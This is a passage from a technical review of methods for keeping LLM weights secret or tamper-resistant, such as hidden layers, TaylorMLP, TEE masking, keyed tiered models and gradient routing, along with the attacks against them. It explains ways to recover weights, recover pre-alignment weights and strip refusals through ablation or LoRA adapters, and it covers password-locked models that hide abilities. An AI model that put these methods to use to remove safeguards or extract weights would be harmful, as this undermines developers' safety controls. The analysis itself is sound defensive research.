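Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why early layers are harder to replace. It describes an infinitely deep transformer with attention modules but no MLPs. According to their lemmas, each layer doubles the part that all token vectors share and multiplies the differences between tokens by a smaller factor, for example at most 1.5. Replacing a layer with a random one can add to the shared part, and each later layer then doubles that addition. Eventually all the vectors point the same way, and the model can't tell tokens apart.

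The position of the substitute matters because it sets the number of doublings. After 100 layers, the differences have grown by a factor of at most 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. A common part that first appears at layer 10 doubles 90 times and grows by a factor of about 10²⁷, which makes it far larger than the differences. If it first appears at layer 70, it grows by a factor of only about 10⁹. With these numbers, the dividing line is about 41% of the way up the network.

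This argument can't explain why the original model works and the copy doesn't, because the doubling applies to the original layers too. Unless an input's token vectors sum to zero, they share a component from the start, so the untouched model collapses in the same way. The case for hiding early layers therefore has to rest on the experiments.

### How strong were the attacks?

Hiding two layers looks as secure as hiding all 80 in a comparison that uses an unrealistically weak attack on the fully hidden model. In the "all layers hidden" test, the attacker trains a 70-billion-parameter network from random weights on 51,000 examples. A real attacker with so little data would start from a public pre-trained model.

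The random substitute is also a weakness. SOLID, Huang and colleagues' method for choosing how many layers to hide, measures the model's loss with random weights in the hidden layers before any training. Starting from the bottom, it hides more layers until this loss reaches 95% of the loss of a completely random model. On Llama2-7B, this initial loss predicts the results of their attacks very well (its correlation with the distillation ratio is −0.98). On the much smaller OPT-350M, it predicts them poorly, and the middle layers are the best ones to hide. But the attacker chooses the starting weights, so the loss with random weights may not predict much about an attack that starts with better ones.

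One alternative is to skip the missing layer. If that layer adds only a little to the residual stream, the next layer receives nearly the same vector without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) deleted blocks of layers and then repaired the models with a small amount of fine-tuning (164 or 328 million tokens of web text, on a single GPU). MMLU scores stayed fairly steady until they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

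In Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues found that hiding any single layer up to about the 24th of 32 defeated their attack. Gromov and colleagues could delete about 11 layers from the same model before its MMLU score collapsed, mostly deep layers, which were easier to delete than shallow ones. The two sets of layers seem to overlap, so for some layers the attacker would probably have gotten a better copy by leaving a gap than by training a random substitute.

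Skipping layers doesn't preserve every ability, since any deletion lowered scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that only the first few layers are critical when a test compares the probabilities of given answers, but that the middle and deeper layers are also essential when the model has to write its own. Hiding deep layers may therefore protect a model's reasoning better than its knowledge. The results also support withholding the very first layers, since an attacker can't skip those.

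An attacker might still find a good starting point for the first layers if a related model is public. Llama2-70B-chat, for example, is a fine-tuned version of a base model that Meta also released. The base model's first two layers are probably close to the hidden ones, so an attacker could use them as replacements without any training. A vendor that pre-trained its own model and published no version of it wouldn't have this problem.

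Recent work on distillation finds that security claims often depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe an attacker by query budget, data budget and type of interaction with the model. They studied a defence that alters a model's outputs to make them less useful for training, and found that it counted as effective under some assumptions about the attacker but not others. The developer of a sealed device should assume that an attacker has a large query budget.

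*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a capable attacker would probably continue with reinforcement learning after distilling, so the distilled copy need not perform as well. Reinforcement learning would help most with a partial copy, such as the one that scored 27.8% on GSM8K, because a copy that scores zero produces almost nothing to reward.

### Releasing the weights in disguise

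*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TaylorMLP, which keeps some weights secret without a server or a sealed device. The developer replaces part of each MLP with a formula that gives almost the same output but runs slowly. Customers can test the model on private data, but anyone who wants to use it at full speed has to ask for the original weights.

Each hidden unit in an MLP receives a number z, adds a bias b, applies an activation function a, and multiplies the result by an output weight W. TaylorMLP approximates the activation function by a Taylor series, a sum of powers of the distance from a chosen point z₀. With u = z₀ + b,

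a(z + b) ≈ a(u) + a′(u)(z − z₀) + ½a″(u)(z − z₀)² + …

The developer multiplies W into each coefficient and publishes only the products:

Θ₀ = W a(u), Θ₁ = W a′(u), Θ₂ = ½W a″(u), …

The method also folds an output bias into Θ₀. With terms up to the fourth power, Llama-3-8B kept its average accuracy of 44% on four tests but took 4.3 times as long to produce each token. With terms up to the eighth power, it took 10.5 times as long.

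To test the protection, Wang, Chuang and colleagues simulated an attacker who replaced the 1.31 billion protected weights with random ones and trained the new weights to reproduce the original model's outputs. On Wikipedia text, the original model had a perplexity of 12.72 (lower is better) and the TaylorMLP version had 12.75. The attacker's copy had 256.62 in the paper's table, or 265.62 in its text, and answered a question by repeating one meaningless word.

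The attack was very small. The attacker trained once on 35,600 web texts in batches of 64, or about 556 updates. The learning rate started at 10⁻⁵ and fell linearly. The AdamW optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by about 0.003 in total. If the random weights had a typical size of 0.02, a common choice, they would have ended close to where they began. Even if the texts averaged 1,000 tokens each, the attacker would have used 36 million tokens, far fewer than Gromov and colleagues used to repair models whose remaining layers were all intact.

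A second test trained copies of Mistral-7B on labelled questions. One copy scored 12% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so the training seems to have broken the model's ability to answer in the expected form. Both tests show only that these short training runs failed, so they don't support the claim that attackers can't rebuild the weights.

An attacker may not need training at all. Wang, Chuang and colleagues call the transformation irreversible but don't prove it, and their formulas point to a way of reversing it. Dividing one published coefficient by the next cancels the secret weight:

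Θ₁ ÷ Θ₂ = 2a′(u) ÷ a″(u)

The activation function is public, so the attacker can look for the value of u that gives this ratio and then calculate W = Θ₁ ÷ a′(u). For example, suppose the developer uses SiLU, as Llama does, and publishes Θ₁ = 1.5 and Θ₂ = 0.75. The ratio is 2, which SiLU gives at u = 0. The slope of SiLU there is 0.5, so W = 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3. If more than one u fits, the attacker can use the later coefficients to tell which is right. The attack is even easier on Llama 3 because its MLPs have no biases, so u equals z₀, which the developer has to publish for the formula to work. The attacker can then recover each weight, up to rounding error, with a single division.

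### Recovering an earlier version

A developer might also keep an earlier version of the weights secret by publishing a model only after safety training. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) that publishing several versions of the same model fine-tuned with LoRA can reveal the original weights.

Each version has the weights

Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

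where W is the secret original and BᵢAᵢ is a low-rank change. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, searches for a W that differs from every published version by a low-rank matrix. Suppose three versions of a matrix are diag(5, 1, 1), diag(1, 7, 1) and diag(1, 1, 4), and each results from a rank-1 change. The only diagonal matrix within a rank-1 change of all three is diag(1, 1, 1), so that is the natural guess for the original.

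Horwitz and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a version of Mistral that had been through alignment training. An attacker who recovers the weights from before that training gets a model that never learned to refuse. The attack needs several readable versions of the same matrix, so it can't recover a layer that the developer never publishes. Developers who want to keep a model's original weights secret therefore have a reason not to publish many LoRA variants of it.

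### A model nobody can copy may still lose its refusals

An attacker who wants to remove refusals doesn't need to know what is in the hidden layers, as long as those layers still run. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang, Chuang and colleagues report testing whether an attacker could remove refusals by editing the public weights. Huang and colleagues did test automatically generated jailbreak prompts on Llama2-7B, but these don't change the weights, so the results don't show whether such editing would work. The prompts succeeded 26.5% of the time with the bottom of the model hidden and 24.9% with nearly all of it hidden and noise added to the output.

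Their customisation results are more informative. With the bottom two layers of Llama2-70B hidden, training on examples of preferred and rejected answers raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.19 to 7.46. A customer who can train the public layers to prefer helpful answers can probably also train them to prefer compliance with harmful requests, so the adaptability the vendor wants also helps an attacker.

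The closest direct evidence is an attack by Lee and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded with the bottom 18 layers frozen. The attack requires the frozen layers' output vectors but not their weights, so it would work the same way if those layers were secret. SOLID hides only one layer in models of about this size.

Hiding the top layers hinders fine-tuning more than hiding the bottom ones, because training the layers below them requires gradients that pass back through the hidden part. The attacker could train a substitute for the top layers and use its gradients, which should be feasible given how well those layers can be copied. Refusal ablation doesn't need these gradients. The attacker can find the refusal direction in the public layers and remove it before the vectors enter the hidden ones, although the hidden layers could still produce a refusal of their own. Ablation is more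 certain to work when the bottom layers are hidden, because the attacker can remove the direction from the vectors as they come out, including anything the hidden layers added along it.

TaylorMLP gives even less protection against ablation. The module's output is a sum of published matrices multiplied by powers of z − z₀. The attacker can make the usual ablation edit to each of these matrices without knowing W. The edited model would be as slow as before, but slowness matters much less to someone who wants a few harmful answers than to a company trying to avoid a licence fee.

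If the developer publishes some of a model's layers and offers no way to run the rest, an attacker can't remove refusals until they have a working substitute for the missing layers. This is the only case in which the difficulty of copying those layers also protects the refusals. Honest users can't run the model either, unless the developer gives them the missing layers under some other form of control.

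## Running the protected part in secure hardware or under encryption

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can let customers run the missing layers without letting them read the weights. TEEs are slow and often short of memory, so most designs put as little of the model in them as possible. The rest runs on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), where the machine's owner can read and change everything.

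### One calculation across the boundary

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which GPUs do quickly. The simplest split designs keep a few layers in the TEE, run the others on the GPU and pass vectors between them openly. More careful designs do nearly all the multiplication on the GPU but disguise what it receives. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the usual pattern as mask, offload and restore.

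Suppose the vector for one token is a = (4, 1) and one row of a weight matrix is (2, 3), so the correct result is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. The TEE picks a random mask r = (7, 5), adds it to the vector and sends (11, 6) to the GPU. The GPU returns 2 × 11 + 3 × 6 = 40. The TEE then subtracts the mask's own contribution, 2 × 7 + 3 × 5 = 29, and gets 11. In general,

W(a + r) − Wr = Wa

These systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so the masked vector is equally likely to be any vector and reveals nothing about a. The TEE applies the activation function to the true result, masks the output and sends it out for the next multiplication. The activation function has to run inside the TEE because it isn't linear. If it were applied to the 40 outside the TEE, subtracting 29 afterward would no longer give the right answer.

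Masking the vector does not keep W secret, because the GPU needs W to multiply by it. To protect the weights, the developer has to keep part of W in the TEE or give the GPU a disguised version of W.

### What it costs to seal a whole model

Running the whole model inside a TEE would avoid the problem, but many TEEs cannot use a GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, ran three image classifiers entirely inside SGX, Intel's TEE, and found them about 37 to 76 times slower than on a GPU. For language models, Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, put latency at 112 times the normal level.

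Memory is the other limit. According to Saini and colleagues, SGX on consumer machines has about 128 MB of protected memory, and TrustZone, the equivalent on Arm chips in phones, has 16 to 64 MB. A single MLP matrix from Llama-3 8B takes 224 MB in the number format that masking requires. Server TEEs can have tens of gigabytes, so their main constraint is computing speed.

Newer hardware may remove the trade-off. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs have a confidential mode that can run entire large models, though Saini and colleagues say such hardware is still hard to get. ASGARD, a system for Arm chips, extends the TEE to cover the chip's built-in accelerator and adds almost no delay, according to its abstract (republished by Security Boulevard, 2026). A developer who can protect the whole model with little overhead has no reason to split it. The attacker then has no weights to edit unless the developer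 adds some for customers to fine-tune.

### Public weights fill the gap

Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested five ways of splitting a model, using one published system for each. Their attacker wanted a copy of a classifier that its developer had fine-tuned from a public model. The attacker downloaded that public model, replaced its weights with the developer's wherever the GPU exposed them, and trained the result on labels from the device. The attacker used fewer than 1% as many labels as the developer had training examples.

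The table gives the copy's accuracy for the network ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The last column shows the copy's average accuracy over three networks and four datasets, divided by the accuracy of a copy made when the TEE holds everything.

| What the TEE holds | System | Copy's accuracy | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 70.1% | 3.92 |
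| The first four layers | Serdab | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | SOTER | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| Activation functions, with the other layers disguised | ShadowNet | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| Small private add-ons to a public model | TEESlice | 10.9% | 1.23 |
| Everything | None | 15.4% | 1.00 |

None of the five published systems did much better than no protection. The attacker started from the same public model even when the TEE held everything, so the difference between 15.4% and the figures above 70% comes from the private weights that the GPU exposed.

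Sealing the first four layers failed against Zhang, Gong and colleagues' attacker, who replaced them with layers from the public model that were already close to the missing ones. Hiding the first two layers of Llama2-70B defeated every attack that Huang and colleagues tried, but their attacker replaced the hidden layers with random weights. The networks also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that sealing a layer gives little protection when a public model has a similar one.

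To reduce copying to the level of a fully sealed model by sealing more layers, the TEE had to do between 82% and 95% of the computation on average, depending on the scheme. The amount needed also varied unpredictably. When AlexNet's deepest layers were sealed, the TEE had to do 39% of the computation on one dataset and 100% on another. *SecureInfer* (2025) argues that choosing layers by depth or weight size suits language models even less, because these models spread sensitive information across layers and attention heads.

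Zhang, Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to training the whole model on private data before splitting it, so that every exposed weight contains private information. Their system, TEESlice, splits the model before training on private data. It leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small extra modules, called slices, that connect its layers. Training then removes the least important slices for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. Only the slices contain private information, and all of them run in the TEE.

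The protected part took about 5% of the computation on average. The split models ran 6 to 47 times as fast as fully sealed ones, but at only 8% to 71% of the speed of an unprotected model. An attacker given up to 30,000 labels could copy a TEESlice model no more easily than a fully sealed one. However, that many labels make even a fully sealed model easier to copy, and the owner of a device can take as long as they like to collect them.

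TEESlice suits a developer who adds a small private part to someone else's public model. A company that pre-trained its own model would have to publish most of it to use the design. TEESlice also can't protect refusals that come from the slices, because an attacker can delete the slices and run the public model alone.

### Shuffled and rescaled weights

A developer can disguise weights instead of leaving them out. Many systems shuffle the columns of each matrix into a secret order, multiply each column by a secret number, or do both. The TEE can undo either change with little computation after the GPU finishes the matrix multiplication.

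In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) noticed that reordering and scaling a matrix's columns doesn't change the direction in which each column points. Suppose a public matrix has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and fine-tuning turns them into (3, 4.1) and (5, 0.1). The developer swaps the columns and doubles them, so the GPU holds (10, 0.2) and (6, 8.2). The attacker can match (10, 0.2) to (5, 0) and (6, 8.2) to (3, 4), because the columns in each pair point in almost the same direction. Comparing their lengths then reveals the factor of two.

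Real fine-tuning moves the columns very little. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 away from its public original and 0.80 away from the next closest public column. Matching each column to the closest public one, followed by a little training, recovered the weights with over 98% accuracy. Against five disguises, including those of SOTER and ShadowNet, the attacker's copies did 1.67 times as well as copies made from outputs alone, compared with 1.70 times for copies made with no protection in place. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

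Wang, Dong and colleagues propose a disguise called ArrowCloak that does change directions. It replaces each column w with

w′ = pw + qv

where p and q are secret numbers that differ between columns and v is one secret vector for the whole matrix. To remove the disguise, the TEE needs only one extra product per token, between the token's vector and v. ArrowCloak leaked only 10% more than sealing the whole model and ran 2.83 times as fast.

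They also argue that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors, a problem that modern cryptography relies on. That problem assumes random errors, but the "errors" in ArrowCloak are the differences between the private and public weights, which the developer doesn't choose at random. In tests, these differences were large enough and looked normally distributed, but this is weaker evidence than a proof.

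The matching attack needs a public model related to the private one, so it wouldn't work against a model that a company had trained from scratch and never published.

### Keeping the largest components

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, divide each matrix into two matrices that add up to the original. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by how strongly each one stretches its input:

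W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The trusted side, which can be a TEE or a cloud server, keeps the first k pieces, and the untrusted host gets the sum of the rest. For example, if W = diag(50, 20, 1, 1) and k = 2, the trusted side keeps diag(50, 20, 0, 0) and the host gets diag(0, 0, 1, 1). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with k = 10, the trusted side does about 0.5% as many multiplications as the host.

Removing fewer than ten pieces from one type of matrix in a single layer raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands in some cases. Refael and colleagues then tried to repair an exposed Phi-2 model by training LoRA adapters on Alpaca. They report that versions with 92% to 97.5% of the computation on the host resisted repair, and that repair became easier as they exposed more of the model.

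That attack was fairly weak. The missing part of each matrix has rank k, so a LoRA adapter of rank k can replace it exactly, but the attacker trained on Alpaca, which is a poorer training signal than the protected model's own outputs. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker could also copy that model's largest components as a first guess.

SLIP masks each vector it sends to the host with a new random mask, r. The trusted side needs each mask's contribution, Wr, in advance, and computing Wr takes as much work as the multiplication handed to the host. SLIP therefore moves the trusted side's work earlier but doesn't eliminate it. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation.

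Their protocol also has a weakness where split layers meet ordinary ones. When the next layer isn't split, the trusted side sends its result to the host without a mask, so the host sees the exact input and output of any single split layer between two ordinary ones. If the activation function is reversible, enough of these pairs give the host linear equations for the secret weights. Refael and colleagues use the same argument to explain why they need masks. A developer would therefore have to split several layers in a row.

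### Rotating the weights

Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, consider a customer who fine-tunes a proprietary model on a rented cloud server. Neither the customer nor the model's developer trusts the cloud company. The TEE multiplies each vector by a secret matrix R and each weight matrix by its inverse, so that the two cancel:

(xᵀR)(R⁻¹W) = xᵀW

If R is a quarter turn, the GPU receives the earlier vector (4, 1) as (1, −4) and the weights (2, 3) as (3, −2). Their product is 3 + 8 = 11, as before.

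R has to be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection) because other random matrices magnify rounding errors. GPT2-XL scored 32.4% on a question-answering test after ordinary fine-tuning, 32.6% with orthogonal matrices and 0% with arbitrary ones. About 5% of the model's parameters stayed in the TEE, which a second GPU simulated in these experiments.

Frikha and colleagues didn't test any attacks. They argue that an observer can't identify the true weights because infinitely many combinations of weights and vectors would produce the same results. But someone copying a model doesn't need the original weights, only weights that work together. Rotations also preserve all lengths and angles. An attacker with a public version of the model could probably find the rotation R by calculating which one best aligns the public weights with the rotated ones, a standard problem with an exact solution.

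### Reusing the noise

Using a fresh mask for every calculation is secure but slow. Saini and colleagues built a TEE-protected version of Llama-3 8B, based on the TransLinkGuard system, and ran it on a real SGX server. With fresh masks, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first token and then generated 0.5 tokens per second.

One shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance, store their contributions, and mix them in new random proportions each time. With ten stored masks, the first token took 3.6 seconds and the speed rose to 18.6 tokens per second.

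The mixtures look random but cover only a few directions. Suppose the TEE stores one mask, (1, 2, 0), and hides (4, 1, 6) by adding five times that mask, which gives (9, 11, 6). The third number is unchanged, and so is twice the first minus the second, which is 7 before and after masking. In Llama-3 8B, these vectors have 14,336 numbers, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 independent combinations unprotected. An attacker who watches enough traffic can work out which directions the masks cover and ignore them.

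In a simulation of this protocol, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one Llama-3 8B layer in about six minutes, and those of one layer in a 405-billion-parameter model in about 101. The rebuilt 8B model matched the original's score on school maths problems and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 under protection. Storing more masks only made the attack take proportionally longer, and a TEE with 128 MB can hold at most about 56 of them. Unlike the attack on shuffled columns, this one doesn't need a related public model.

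SOTER and TSQP reuse stored vectors by design when they check the GPU's work. TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet don't necessarily reuse them, but Saini and colleagues argue that they would have to at the scale of a modern language model. SLIP follows the same mask-and-restore pattern but with fresh masks, so the attack doesn't apply to it unless whoever deploys it reuses stored masks instead.

### Encryption and broken hardware

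Homomorphic encryption could remove the need for a TEE. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Saini and colleagues consider it too slow for interactive language models. Refael and colleagues note that most work on it aims to protect users' data rather than a model's weights.

Cryptographic obfuscation, which would let customers run a program without learning how it works, is even further from practical use. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate that a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1 takes 23.5 minutes to obfuscate, 11.6 GB to store and 77 seconds to run.

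Developers are therefore left with TEEs, and all the security arguments above depend on the TEE working. An attacker who has the device can also measure its timing, memory access and power use. Saini and colleagues list earlier attacks of this kind, including one that read a language model's tokens through a processor's cache and one that inferred a network's architecture from its power consumption. Other attacks have broken TEEs directly. In 2018, Foreshadow extracted secrets from SGX, and in 2025, TEE.fail extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD server chips using cheap equipment attached to the memory. If every customer's device contains the same weights, one successful attack is enough to leak them to everybody.

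### Secret and unaltered, but still open to misuse

*Confidentiality* means that the attacker can't read the protected weights. *Integrity* means that the attacker can't change them or, in a stronger sense, can't change any part of the calculation. Most of these systems aim at confidentiality because their designers worry about copying. Someone who wants to remove refusals can edit the layers that supply the protected weights' input or use their output, while leaving the protected weights secret and intact.

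Disguising the vectors doesn't prevent this. Suppose the device shuffles every token vector into the same secret order. In the earlier two-number example, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were (5, 3) and (0, 3). After shuffling, they become (3, 5) and (3, 0). The attacker can still easily see the difference and remove it without learning the order. Masks hide the vectors better, but the GPU's owner can still add a fixed vector to every result, and that vector remains after the TEE subtracts the mask. Homomorphic encryption has the same weakness, since its purpose is to let a computer change numbers that the computer's owner can't read.

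Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, add a check to SLIP that catches such changes. Before inference, the trusted side picks a secret random vector z and calculates zW. When the host returns a result y for the input a, the trusted side tests whether

z · y = (zW) · a

Suppose W has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 1), and a = (4, 1), so the correct answer is (11, 5). With z = (1, 2), zW is (4, 5) and both sides equal 21. If the host returns (11, 4) instead, the left side is 19 and the trusted side stops the calculation. The check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. For a 32-layer network and a prime of about two billion, a single check per layer would miss a change with probability at most 1 in 67 million.

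SOTER's weaker check mixes test vectors with known answers into the real data. SOTER builds these tests from ten stored vectors, and Saini and colleagues showed that this lets the GPU's owner recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

A sound check on every layer would freeze the weights on the GPU as well as those in the TEE, because any edit would change the results and stop the model. This could protect refusals from edits for as long as the attacker couldn't build a working copy without the TEE. But honest customers would also lose the ability to fine-tune.

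If the developer allows adapters, the TEE has to accept results that differ from the original model's, and the check can't distinguish a medical adapter from one that removes refusals. In ObfuscaTune, keeping the weights secret did little to hinder training. Fine-tuning worked about as well as on an unprotected model, using adapters that sat outside the TEE and covered all the attention and linear layers.

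### A chip with its weights built in

Taalas's HC1 chip is the clearest example of integrity without control over behaviour. It has a single model, Llama-3.1 8B, built into its circuitry (CNX Software, 2026), so software can't rewrite the weights. The weights aren't secret, because anyone can download the model from Meta.

Taalas also advertises support for fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, so the chip computes W + BA with a permanent W and a replaceable BA. Refusal ablation is a rank-1 adapter, as explained earlier, so permanent weights don't prevent it if the chip accepts adapters on the matrices that write to the residual stream. In the single-layer tests described earlier, ablating two output matrices could stop the ordinary instruction-tuned version of this model from refusing. Written as adapters, one such edit takes 26,624 numbers (8,192 for the attention matrix and 18,432 for the MLP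 matrix), compared with the model's eight billion permanent weights.

The attacker could work out those numbers on a downloaded copy of the model and then load them onto the chip. The numbers might need some adjustment because, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the HC1 stores its weights in coarse 3-bit and 6-bit formats. To prevent the attack, the operator would have to control which adapters the chip loads, for example by accepting only those they have tested and signed.

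## Locking a capability inside a small set of weights

Most of the protections described so far are applied after training, but a developer can also choose during training which weights will hold a capability. If nearly all of a model's virology knowledge is in 5% of its weights, the developer can delete those weights before release or publish them in a form that works only with a key.

This kind of protection guards against an attacker who wants a capability that the public model lacks. Its strength depends on how much training the attacker needs to restore the capability and how much of the capability remains in the other weights.

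### A password in the prompt

The simplest lock opens when the user's prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well with the password and to imitate a much weaker model without it. They wanted the locks to be broken, because they built them to find out whether evaluators could uncover hidden abilities.

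The locks were easy to break. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths, fine-tuning on a single good answer to a prompt without the password was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, including some behind a different password. When the attacker had only poor answers to train on but could recognise good ones, reinforcement learning often worked too.

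Leakage is total here because the whole capability stays in the released weights, and the password affects only whether the model uses it. The lock therefore has the same weakness as a refusal, since an attacker only has to change the model's behavior without teaching it anything new.

### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali and colleagues apply the key to the network instead of putting it in the prompt. In a Tiered Language Model, the developer publishes every weight, and the key is a list of parts of the network to swap. The model runs as published unless a user has the key and makes the swaps, which produce a second model from the same weights.

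Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two MLP neurons, along with the weights that connect them to the residual stream. The two always come from different layers. Swapping two neurons within one layer would change nothing, because an MLP adds up its neurons' outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

Swapping neurons between layers does change the result. Suppose the first layer has one neuron that adds ReLU(x − 1) to the stream, and the second has one that adds 2 × ReLU(x). An input of 2 becomes 2 + 1 = 3 after the first layer and 3 + 6 = 9 after the second. If the user swaps the neurons, the same input becomes 2 + 4 = 6 and then 6 + 5 = 11.

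A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because the swaps would break it. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to learn from the start to work in both arrangements.

Call the weights that the key moves S (about 5% of the model) and the rest R. In the first stage of training, both arrangements practise on ordinary public text, but they don't have equal influence:

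update to S = gradient from the keyed arrangement

update to R = ½ × gradient from the public arrangement + ½ × gradient from the keyed arrangement

The public arrangement also contains the weights in S, in the wrong layers, but its performance does not affect how they are updated. It can improve only through changes to R, so it learns to depend less on S. Later changes to S should then have little effect on the public model.

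In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on the private data, using the keyed arrangement:

loss = loss on private data + β × drift of the public model

The drift is the KL divergence between the public model's predictions on public text before and during this stage. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1. A larger β keeps the public model closer to its original behaviour but makes the private data harder to learn.

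Running both arrangements at every step would roughly double the compute needed for pre-training. Running the keyed arrangement only every twentieth step worked almost as well and added about 5%. The public model also needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

The key for a model of 650 million parameters is about 13 kilobytes, roughly 860 times smaller than a comparable LoRA adapter. Authorised users can easily share or leak a key that small. The developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a leaked key unlocks every copy permanently.

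In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is instead the true values of a small set of sensitive weights that the developer has altered in the locked copy. An attacker could try to retrain those weights, much as they would train a substitute for a withheld layer. In a Tiered Language Model, the attacker already has every value and lacks only the positions.

### What the key kept secret

El Feghali and colleagues trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters. The larger one learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens, but its Spanish improved only when it ran with the key. It also learned to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares its answers with reference answers, it won more than 85% of the time with the key and about 15% without it.

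They used the smaller model to test memory for facts. They invented 400 people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and trained the keyed arrangement on their biographies. The model recalled all 400 with the key and none without it.

They then had an attacker fine-tune all the weights of the published model with half of the biographies and without the key. After 100 passes through the data, the model had learned that half perfectly but still recalled nothing from the other half. El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password locks, which an attacker can break with a small share of the private data.

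The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two experiments locked different things. The biographies are random, so one invented person's salary can't be inferred from another's. An attacker could pass this test only if training on half the biographies happened to undo the swaps. The result is still good news for a developer whose secret is a set of facts that nobody can find elsewhere. But Greenblatt and colleagues tested skills such as coding, where one example can be enough to get a model to use an ability it already has. Locking the same 400 biographies behind a password and running the same attack would show whether the new kind of key made the difference.

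The result on the attacker's own half of the data is more worrying. El Feghali and colleagues repeated the attack on an ordinary model and on a tiered model that hadn't yet seen any private data. Both learned the attacker's half about as fast as the model in the original attack. The lock therefore didn't slow down an attacker who had the data, so the locking factor κ was about 1 on this task.

For many capabilities, the training data is easy to get. An attacker who wanted the locked Spanish ability could fine-tune the public model on Spanish web pages, and these results give no reason to expect that to be harder than it would be on an ordinary model. All the reported attacks used the biographies, so they don't show how quickly an attacker could relearn a language or a skill.

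In a second attack, El Feghali and colleagues assumed that part of the key had leaked. They applied 100 random subsets of the correct swaps at each subset size. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. They conclude that the key behaves "more like a cryptographic secret" than a soft form of access control.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because recall can stay at zero even if each correct swap makes the right salary slightly more probable. If its probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model would still give the wrong answer every time, but an attacker who knew a few of the private facts could measure the increase and keep the swaps that caused it. Ordinary English text might also provide a signal, since the keyed arrangement learned to predict it well.

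Guessing the whole key at once is hopeless, because even the 180-million-parameter model's key contains about 48,000 bits of information. Finding it piece by piece could be far easier. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try this kind of structured search and have no cryptographic proof of security.

The published weights also contain clues. After training on private data, the MLP neurons in S tended to have smaller weights than the others. A simple test based on weight size identified members of S with an F1 score of 0.54, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. To use this test, the attacker would need to know how many units the key moves, and the test shows only which units move, not where they go. But a neuron trained in layer 3 may fit its old neighbours better than its new ones in layer 9, and an attacker could look for that too.

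### Training a capability into removable weights

A developer who doesn't need to give outsiders the capability can delete the weights that hold it. Ordinary layers are poor candidates for deletion because the model uses them for everything. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced *gradient routing*, which avoids this problem by controlling which weights learn from which data.

Suppose a model computes y = (a + b)x, and the developer plans to delete b after training. On ordinary examples, the developer sets b to 0 and trains only a. On virology examples, the model uses both a and b, but the developer trains only b. If the right multiplier is 2 for ordinary examples and 5 for virology, training ends with a = 2 and b = 3. Deleting b leaves a model that multiplies everything by 2, just as it would if it had been trained only on the ordinary examples.

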